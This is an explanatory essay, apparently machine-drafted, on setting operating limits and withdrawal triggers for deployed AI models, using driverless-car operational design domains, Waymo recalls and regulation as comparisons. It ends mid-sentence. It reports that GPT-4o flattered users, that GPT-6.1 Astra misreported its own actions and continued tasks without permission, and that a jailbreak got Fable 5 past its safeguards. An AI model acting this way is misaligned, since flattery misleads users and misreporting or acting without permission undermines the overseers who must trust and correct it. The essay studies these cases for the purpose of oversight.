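# When to pull a deployed AI model from service: setting the limits in advance

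## What does it mean to approve a model within limits and to withdraw it when they are crossed?

Before an organization puts an artificial intelligence (AI) model into service, it can decide where and how the model may run and what would make the organization withdraw it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once had to decide whether to withdraw a model without having prepared for that decision. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and fed their doubts and anger, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its published principles discouraged such sycophancy, but none of its release tests tracked it. The company therefore had no written limit to act on.

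An operating envelope is the written set of conditions and behaviors within which an organization has approved a model to run. Makers of driverless cars write something similar, the operational design domain, which lists the roads, weather and speeds they designed a driving system for. Whoever enforces an envelope can err by leaving a faulty model in service or by pulling a sound one that people depend on.

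### What the approval covers

Users interact with a deployed model, which combines a particular version of the weights with a system prompt, tools and safeguards. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are stored in a file, and people talk about "the model" as if it were only that file. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the provider places ahead of each conversation. The model can call the tools, such as web search, and the safeguards screen requests and answers.

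A change to the weights, system prompt, tools or safeguards can change how a deployed model behaves. A language model computes its answer from its weights and all the text it is given, so a new line in the system prompt becomes part of the input to every answer. A tool gives the model more text and turns some of its output into actions. A safeguard can stop an answer or send the question to another model.

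Small changes can make a deployed AI product worse. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, the programming assistant from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, complained that its quality had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the assistant kept forgetting why it had done things. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt capping most final answers at 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm in that line, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line after four days. The changes did not affect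 the models that customers reached directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

In a much uglier case in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. The company blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

One set of weights can also be deployed as two models. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. Mythos 5 runs with some of those safeguards lifted, so approval of Fable 5 does not cover it.

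So an approval has to apply to the whole configuration, and European rules partly reflect this. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for providers of the most advanced models, commits them to report each model version they offer and to supply the system prompt. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers changes that go beyond an earlier approval. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

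### From a blocked request to retirement

Most responses to a problem stop well short of withdrawing a model, and the mildest apply only to single requests. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that, on its current Fable models, it blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning and gives no answer. It can send requests about offensive hacking, and many about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, to a less capable model and notify the user. A weaker answer is usually more useful to the person asking than a refusal, and neither measure affects other users' service.

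The next step up is to limit who may use the model and what it may do. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework that borrows from cybersecurity incident response, gives the fullest list of such limits. A developer can bar particular users or admit only those on a list, cap the number of prompts per hour, shorten the text a model can take in, cut off its tools, or forbid high-stakes applications. It can also combine these limits. In one hypothetical scenario in the paper, a company discovers that criminals are running its model as an autonomous agent, so it lowers the hourly prompt cap for everyone except listed customers with safety-critical uses, such as emergency services.

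A rollback replaces a model version with an earlier one that is known to be acceptable. It helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and O'Brien and colleagues consider cases where a developer cannot be sure of that and has to withdraw several versions at once. Suspension temporarily removes all users' access to the model. Retirement removes it permanently and may include destroying the weights.

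A developer can restrict a model's use only in ways it has built the means to enforce. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied only to some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for everyone. It began restoring access only at the end of the month, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

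The government's letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown the same day. Anthropic could act this quickly because the models are hosted, meaning that they run on computers the developer or its partners control and users only send requests to them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, it can stop offering the file, but it cannot withdraw the copies that others have made, and the owners of those copies can run them without its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". A theft or leak of the weights has much the same effect as publishing them. A developer that wants to keep the option of withdrawal should therefore leave the decision to publish until last.

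The EU AI Act divides the strongest of these measures into two kinds. A "recall" aims to return a system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that its professional users already have. A "withdrawal" aims to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Under *Article 93*, as the European Commission publishes it, the Commission may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Switching off a system already in use is closer to the Act's recall, and Anthropic spoke of "recalling" a model in June 2026. In what follows, "withdrawal" covers both and means taking a model out of service for its users, temporarily or permanently. A rollback is the withdrawal of one version with a replacement ready.

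### Triggers, and two ways to be wrong

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges someone to take a specific action once it is met. For example, a company might commit that its head of safety will restore the previous version within four hours if the model misreports its own actions in more than 1 of every 1,000 sampled conversations. That commitment has a measurable condition, a responsible person and an action with a deadline. A promise to "respond appropriately to deception" has none of these, so almost any response would satisfy it.

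Triggers can fail in both directions.

| | The model is within its envelope | The model has left its envelope |
|---|---|---|
| **A trigger fires** | False trigger: users lose a sound model | The organization acts with good reason |
| **No trigger fires** | Service rightly continues | Missed trigger: a faulty model stays in service |

When a fault sets off no trigger, the monitoring may have failed or someone may have set the limit too loosely. It may also be that nobody had written a trigger for that kind of fault, as with GPT-4o.

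Without written limits, it is hard to tell whether an order to withdraw a model was a false trigger. The US government issued its order in June 2026 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. If Anthropic was right, the order was a false trigger. But outsiders could not check either side's position, because governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", as Anthropic said after the dispute ended, and the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

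### Conditions, behavior and capabilities

Some limits cover who uses the model, for what purpose and with which tools. The EU AI Act makes these part of a system's "intended purpose", which includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider sets out in its instructions and sales material. A hospital might approve a model for drafting letters and later find staff asking it about drug doses. The model itself may be working properly, and the obvious remedy is to stop that use or test the model for it.

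Limits on behavior concern what the model does under the conditions its operator approved. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had regressed in two respects. Pearl (2026), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and that it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. At the time of the GPT-4o update, by contrast, OpenAI used its deception tests more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

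A capability is something a model can do when someone tries to make it, even if it never does so in ordinary use. Laboratories' policies often set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. A model that reaches a threshold may still be fit for service. Anthropic kept its first Mythos-class model from the general public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, then released Fable 5 in June behind new classifiers. Capabilities can also grow after release, even if the weights stay the same. O'Brien and colleagues note that outsiders attach new tools to a model, automate the writing of prompts or build agent software around it. Launch-day test results may therefore understate what the deployed model can do.

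It matters whether a policy names only the model's capabilities or also its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. Under the European Commission's chapter, providers define their risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities. A policy that covered only capabilities would have given OpenAI no reason to pull the GPT-4o update, because the model's capabilities were never the problem.

### Why write the limits down first

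People deciding whether to pull a model during an incident have reasons to wait. O'Brien and colleagues list financial, legal and reputational harm to the company, and the fear that less careful competitors will get ahead. They expect this pressure to grow as customers build a model into their own products. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. Even without a crisis, a company may put favorable numbers ahead of warnings. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but the company went by the good results of its user trials and released it. An organization that sets its limit months earlier doesn't yet know which launch or customers the limit will hurt.

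Setting limits in advance may also save time. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the Grok update of July 2025 was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, but staff had already noticed bad replies that morning and begun to investigate. Nobody outside xAI can tell how many of those hours a preset trigger would have saved, but it would have settled whether to switch the bot off before investigating. For failures that spread fast, O'Brien and colleagues suggest restrictions that take effect automatically.

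Publishing a limit also makes a company more accountable, because anyone with access to the measurements can see whether it broke its word by keeping a model running beyond that limit. Without a published limit, the company can always claim that the case was hard to judge.

The main objection to a list of triggers is that only judgment can deal with problems no one foresaw. The GPT-4o case supports this. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy, and the nearest thing to a warning was an informal judgment, the testers' unease. If OpenAI had drawn up triggers that March, it might well have left sycophancy out of those too. Claude Code users complained of faults before Anthropic could reproduce them in its own evaluations. O'Brien and colleagues accept the point and keep manual triggers alongside the automatic ones, so that people can act when thresholds fail to identify a problem.

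This is a strong argument against relying on triggers alone, but a weaker one against having them, because a trigger still leaves a company free to withdraw a model early. It only prevents the company from keeping the model running after a limit is crossed, though that does hurt users whenever the written limit turns out to be wrong. The rule can also include judgment. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when trials with users look good, so testers' unease is now a recognized reason to block a launch, which it was not in April 2025. However, that commitment covers only launches and sets no limit for a model already in use.

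## How do driverless cars define where they may operate, and what takes them off the road?

Regulators license driverless cars only under stated conditions, so companies have to write limits for systems already in use. Each driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), a term from J3016, the classification of driving automation published by the engineering association SAE International. J3016 defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" is "specifically designed to function" (quoted in Shakeri, 2024, *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles*). These conditions can include roads, weather, place and time of day.

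J3016 also ranks systems by how much of the driving they leave to a person. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road. At Level 3, it does all the driving inside its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no driver inside its ODD and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 robotaxis.

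### Writing the domain down

A standard known as ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), gives companies a common way to write an ODD. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization. The draft that it sent out for comment, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), sorts operating conditions under three headings:

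- Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as zones, lanes, signs, road surfaces and junctions, along with temporary structures on the road.
- Environmental conditions are temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and the car's data connection.
- Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the car itself.

Under each heading, a company writes statements that permit a condition (inclusions), rule it out (exclusions), or make it depend on another condition (conditional statements). The draft also calls for objective boundaries. A limit of 8 mm of rain per hour is objective because engineers can measure it, whereas they could disagree about what counts as "heavy rain".

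A short ODD for an imaginary Level 4 taxi service might look like this:

| Heading | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Public roads in a mapped area of 60 km², with speed limits up to 65 km/h | Inclusion |
| Scenery | Tunnels, unpaved roads and closed lanes | Exclusion |
| Environmental conditions | Rain up to 8 mm per hour | Inclusion |
| Environmental conditions | Snowfall, or visibility below 150 m | Exclusion |
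| Dynamic elements | Car's own speed up to 65 km/h | Inclusion |
| Dynamic elements | In rain above 4 mm per hour, car's own speed up to 45 km/h | Conditional |

This taxi may drive at 45 km/h, but not at 60 km/h, when rain is falling at 6 mm per hour. At 9 mm per hour, it is outside its operational design domain (ODD) at any speed.

Shakeri, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, treats a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it may operate, as a logical test that a given set of conditions either passes or fails. Three types of road, with or without pedestrians, give six combinations, and an ODD restricted to motorways without pedestrians allows only one. Ten attributes with four values each give more than a million combinations, so no company can test a car in all of them before launch, even though a car's conditions are much easier to list than a chatbot's.

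A driverless car's operational design domain (ODD) grows as the company gains approval for more places. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger deployment ODD for the company on 21 November 2025, adding parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento.

### Leaving the domain

A car may reach the edge of its ODD in the middle of a trip. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, has narrow limits. According to Shakeri's summary, the version Mercedes described in 2023 worked only on German motorways in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels. Heavy rain, heavy fog or a construction site made the system hand control back to the driver.

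To do that, the system first has to detect that it is approaching the boundary. Its cameras might pick up the construction site, or the site might be marked on a map.

The system also has to detect the boundary early enough. If the driver gets ten seconds to respond, a car at 60 km/h covers 167 m in that time. If the driver does nothing, gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes another 46 m. The system therefore needs a margin of at least 213 m between detecting the construction site and reaching it.

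A car has no such distance before it reaches a rain limit, so the operator has to act while the rain is still below the limit. The imaginary taxi service has a limit of 8 mm per hour, and its operator could start sending cars to parking places at 6 mm per hour. If the rain strengthens by 1 mm per hour each minute, the cars have two minutes to get there. A wider margin gives them more time but interrupts more trips that could have finished.

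The system then prompts the driver to take over. If the driver responds, the trip continues under human control. If not, the system must perform what ISO calls a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition. This is the stable state, usually a safe stop, that a driving system must reach when it cannot continue.

Level 2 requires much less planning because the driver is already watching the road and has to notice when conditions become unsuitable, whether or not the system detects it. A Level 4 car may have nobody on board who can drive, so the system has to reach the minimal risk condition without help. Its operator can also prevent many exits by refusing trips that would take the car outside its operating limits.

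Stopping in a parking bay is safer than stopping in a live traffic lane, so the car's system has to choose where to stop, using the same sensors and software that may have caused the problem. An unneeded stop can also hold up other people.

### Conditions that the car cannot measure

ISO 34503 helps a company describe its cars' operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they are designed to operate in, but ISO states that the standard does not cover how to monitor the ODD's attributes. Shakeri points out that engineers do not agree on what to monitor. The ODD is part of the design and stays the same during a trip, so it makes sense to monitor the conditions around the car at a given moment, which ISO calls the current operational domain, and compare them with the ODD.

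That comparison works only for conditions that the system can measure. A camera can show water on a road but may not show how deep it is. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down but kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

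Waymo changed what it calls the cars' "approved scope of operation" the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The limit now depended on an area's weather forecast, which the company could measure, rather than on conditions its cars could not reliably judge. A limit based on forecasts is bound to keep some cars off roads that never flood.

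In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars drove into freeway construction zones because they either put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognize the construction zone. If an ODD excludes closed lanes, a car that does not recognize a closed lane will not detect that it has left its ODD, so any trigger that depends on detecting this will fail.

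Independent sources of information can make a driverless car less dependent on recognizing traffic cones itself. Waymo's remedy included better ways to identify planned construction zones in advance and more scope for remote staff to assist a car that has entered one. But a list of planned zones will not include a lane that a crew has just closed.

### Dangerous driving inside the domain

Even perfect monitoring of the ODD would miss many faults, because a car can drive dangerously in conditions its maker approved. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was picking up children. It was daylight, the weather was clear, the road was dry and the speed limit was 35 mph, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Neither the weather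 nor the road would have set off an ODD trigger.

The car stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The deployed system therefore included the remote staff as well as the software, much as a deployed chatbot includes its system prompt and tools.

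A company therefore needs a second kind of trigger, based on how the cars behave. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that the US standards organization UL first published in 2020, provides for this with safety performance indicators. A company that follows the standard writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument rests on many specific claims, such as that the cars stop for school buses. A safety performance indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to one of these claims.

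Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, distinguishes these safety performance indicators from ordinary performance figures. A company may track how smooth its rides are and try to improve them after a bad month. But when a safety performance indicator crosses its threshold, a claim in the safety case has turned out to be false. The company has to find out why and fix the car or revise the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

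Koopman also wants indicators for events that come well before a serious crash. Driving in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles before its death rate was informative. Violations around school buses are far more common and can show a fault within weeks.

One such indicator could work as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters, and its fleet meets 20,000 such buses a week. A fleet that only just meets this claim will average two violations a week. If violations are independent, chance alone will produce four or more in about one week in seven, and six or more in about one week in 60.

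The company could set a warning limit of four violations in a week, which would start an investigation, and a withdrawal limit of six, which would keep the cars off school routes until engineers find the cause. If a software update made the cars five times worse than the claim allows, they would average ten violations a week and have a 93% chance of reaching the withdrawal limit in the first week. A lower limit would make it more likely that such a fault is caught, but sound cars would also be withdrawn more often.

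The calculation assumes that someone counts the violations correctly. If a car's software wrongly classifies passing a school bus as allowed, the car might record nothing unusual. In Austin, cameras on the school buses film vehicles that fail to stop, which gives investigators a count that does not depend on Waymo's software.

### Cruise loses its permits

The best-known withdrawal of a driverless fleet followed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling over is usually safer than staying stopped in a lane, but the system had not recognized that she was under the car.

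The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, effective immediately. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first not shown it the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Within days Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A later paper from the California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both permits.

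The DMV acted on its judgment about one severe event and about whether it could trust the company's account, and none of its grounds contained a number. The judgment about trust is hard to replace with a threshold, because every indicator depends on the company reporting honest data.

### Why a recall seldom stops the fleet

Waymo issued at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, and most of its cars kept carrying passengers throughout.

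In American vehicle law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal declaration that its product has a safety defect, together with a remedy. The owner of a private car usually gets a letter and takes the car to a garage. Waymo owns its fleet and can send it new software, so a recall may only record a repair the company has already made. Such a recall is a much weaker measure than a "recall" under the EU AI Act, which can mean disabling a system.

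In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault behind its school-bus recall to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to make way.

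Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers investigated in October, after such events became more frequent, and an internal committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. Waymo installed it on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided to recall the 3,067 cars on 2 December, two weeks after they had all been repaired.

The cars had meanwhile received 12 traffic citations, though no collisions resulted. The federal investigation also began before the recall, on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt for the investigation.

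The Washington Times reported that Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal school bus passes by Waymo's cars by 20 November, five of them after Waymo told the district that the software was fixed. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that they would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB's case shows that Waymo's cars were still driving past bus stops at pick-up time in January.

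There is a reasonable argument for leaving the fleet on the road. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If so, withdrawing every car could put passengers and pedestrians at greater risk. Human drivers also often fail to stop for school buses. Five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident, and Waymo's safety board considered human drivers' violation rates before it decided on the recall.

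The district had asked Waymo only to limit where and when its cars ran, which would have left most of the service running. The case for that limit became stronger as violations continued. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the 2025 remedy had worked. Most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The district's proposal looks like the better choice in hindsight, and even in December 2025 it was a precaution that required little of Waymo.

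### Twice off the freeway

Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars entered construction zones. In April 2026, it reviewed six events in Phoenix in which cars had passed signs for closed ramps and entered planned construction zones on the freeway. It limited freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The company's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

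Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 8 June, nearly three weeks after the committee's decision had taken the cars off freeways. Updated software began reaching the cars on 16 June, and Waymo started to return to freeways on 25 June.

The repair did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". A department spokesperson said the incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

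Waymo then also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", though its cars could still use ordinary streets (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 19 November the company filed two more recalls. It had not yet finished a remedy for the first, which concerned closed freeway lanes. The second concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed that update on 6 November (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

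| Fault | Cars recalled | Restriction on driving | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | None in Waymo's recall report | Installed by 17 November 2025, before the recall |
| Flooded faster roads | 3,791 | Weather and map limits from 20 April 2026 | Final remedy in development when Waymo filed in May |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway driving restricted from 19 May 2026, resuming from 25 June | Installed by 29 June 2026 |
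| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | California ban from 11 November 2026, then a halt in all markets | In development in late November |
| Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | None reported | Installed by 6 November 2026, before the recall |

Fewer cars entered the closure on Route 101 than had entered construction zones on 18 May, yet the official response was harsher. This makes sense because in May the company could still say it would find and remove the cause. By November it had reported doing so, and the same kind of event had happened again. A recurrence after a repair is evidence about how well the company understands the fault, as well as about the cars, and would make a good trigger on its own.

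Waymo's three detailed recall reports contain no threshold that obliged the company to act. They describe committees that looked at events and made decisions, sometimes within a day. The company may have such thresholds internally, but the public cannot tell from these reports whether it acted on time by its own standards.

### The rules in 2026

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or the weather in which its cars drive, whenever public safety requires it. All of these except fleet size are already part of a car's operational design domain (ODD), so the regulator can narrow the ODD without closing the service. It did this to Waymo in November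 by changing the company's permit to exclude freeways. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

Emergency officials can shrink the permitted area even faster by sending a company an electronic order to keep its cars out of a zone. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. If it doesn't comply, it can lose part or all of its permit.

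The rules also change what companies must report to the California DMV about cars in use. Companies used to report every "disengagement", meaning every time a test vehicle left autonomous mode, even as a precaution. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. The department now wants reports of cases where a test driver had to take over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. Companies must also report hard braking and vehicles that become stuck.

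Reports of malfunctions may still miss a car that works as programmed but breaks the law, as Waymo's cars did around school buses. Another part of the rules covers some of these cases by letting police officers issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car commit a violation. Officers have been able to do this since 1 July 2026, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). These notices come from outside the company, but only when an officer sees the violation.

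A standing order from NHTSA, the federal regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The school-bus violations of 2025 involved no collisions, so NHTSA could not have learned of them from crash reports.

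The United Nations adopted UN Regulation No. 185, its first regulation for fully driverless systems, on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life, and to keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). National authorities grant approvals under such UN regulations and can withdraw them if vehicles no longer conform.

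Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the rules, told the UN vehicle forum in March that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service (meeting report, GlobalAutoRegs). This approach suits a technology whose faults often appear only after launch. It also leaves much of the choice of thresholds to manufacturers.

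## Can such limits be written for a general-purpose model?

Engineers can measure most of the conditions in a car's operational design domain (ODD), and they can reason about values between the ones they have tested. A car that drives safely in 4 mm and in 8 mm of rain per hour will probably manage 6 mm. A language model accepts any text, and text has no such scale. "Can I move my savings into the bond fund?" and "Should I move my savings into the bond fund?" differ by one word, but a bank might let its customer-service model answer only the first.

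Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, trace part of the problem to the lack of a way to measure how close two requests are in meaning. Two sentences with nearly the same words can differ greatly in meaning, and two with different words can mean the same thing. Without such a measure, testers learn little from one good answer about how the model will handle a similar question. An operator also can't keep a safety margin the way a taxi company does when it parks its cars before the rain reaches the limit.

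The number of possible inputs makes this worse. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁸⁰ different sequences. Most are gibberish, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of the rest.

Developers can also give a model almost any tool. A model that carries out tasks by calling tools is called an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payments company Stripe connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and that its teams keep creating and changing agents on it. Limits on tools are still the easiest to write, because software can check each tool call against a list of permitted ones and block the rest without understanding the conversation.

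### Choosing a use first

One way to make the problem smaller is to approve a model only for a particular job. Khlaaf (2023) proposed this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits that came out well before the other proposals discussed here. Khlaaf argued that nobody can evaluate the safety of a general-purpose model without an operational design domain (ODD), because it has too many applications. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

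Khlaaf's ODD for AI has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race, and the organization's assets. Assessors work through combinations of these and record the hazards. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because its training data represented that skin poorly.

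Protected characteristics and assets describe who or what could be harmed, whereas a car's ODD describes where it may drive. The list is therefore more useful for finding risks before approval than for setting a boundary to monitor afterwards. Khlaaf's stronger point is that each intended use needs its own assessment.

This leaves much of the task of writing limits to whoever deploys the model for a particular job. A bank can say what its agent is for, but a developer that offers an assistant to the public for any purpose can say very little under "application". The developer therefore has to rely more on forbidden behaviors and on the capability thresholds in laboratories' policies.

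### Listing what an agent may do

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "agent operational envelope" with five parts. One of its examples is an agent that helps a financial company detect money laundering.

- **Permissions (Π)** are the actions it may take. It may flag a transaction or file a report, but it may not approve a loan.
- **Domain (Σ)** is the set of subjects it may reason about, such as sanctions and identity checks.
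- **Safety properties (Φ)** must hold in every run. For example, the agent must never tell a customer that the company has reported them for suspicious activity.
- **Governance rules (Γ)** are the regulations that bind its decisions.
- **Autonomy level (Λ)** runs from L0, where a person approves every action, to L3, where the agent acts alone within its envelope and reports afterwards.

A run complies with the envelope if, at every step, the action is in Π, the subject is in Σ, and every property in Φ and rule in Γ holds. Shakeri describes the same kind of pass-or-fail test for cars, but here only the permissions test is as easy to apply as a speed limit. To check the subject or a safety property, a person or another model usually has to interpret the text, and either can get it wrong.

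Hsu, a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks, and his colleagues divide the limits into four parts: how much the agent does alone, its operational design domain (ODD), the actions it may take, and the controls around it. Their ODD covers the use, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. Their draft sorts actions into 12 classes, largely by how hard they are to reverse. Reading a record comes first, and moving funds comes much later, since the bank may not get the money back. A bank has to list the classes it prohibits as well as those it permits.

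On actions alone, the draft ranks an agent that reads records without supervision as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. That approval may be a weak check, because people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention. Hsu and colleagues therefore count an agent as human-approved only if the logs show that reviewers take time over its proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. They also suggest slipping harmless but wrong proposals into the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as more autonomous, even if its settings require human approval.

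For platforms like Stripe's, where the set of agents keeps changing, one proposal is a ceiling on what any agent on the platform can do. For instance, the platform's software might block all agents from moving funds. Such a ceiling limits the damage an agent can do, but it isn't evidence that a particular agent does its job well.

### Checking the limits in order

Some limits can only be checked once the agent has started work. Bensalem and colleagues use the example of a care robot that a caregiver sends to Rooms 12, 15 and 18, and they describe three layers of checks. The first compares the robot's plan with the instruction and the rules, and would reject a visit during rest hours. The second compares the robot's surroundings with its operational design domain (ODD), and blocks the visit to Room 15 because the room is closed for a clinical procedure. This layer also sets which tools the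 robot may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint. The third controls the robot's movements, including the force of its arm.

Each layer guarantees something that the next one assumes, which is why engineers call the method assume-guarantee reasoning. The chance that the whole run is safe is

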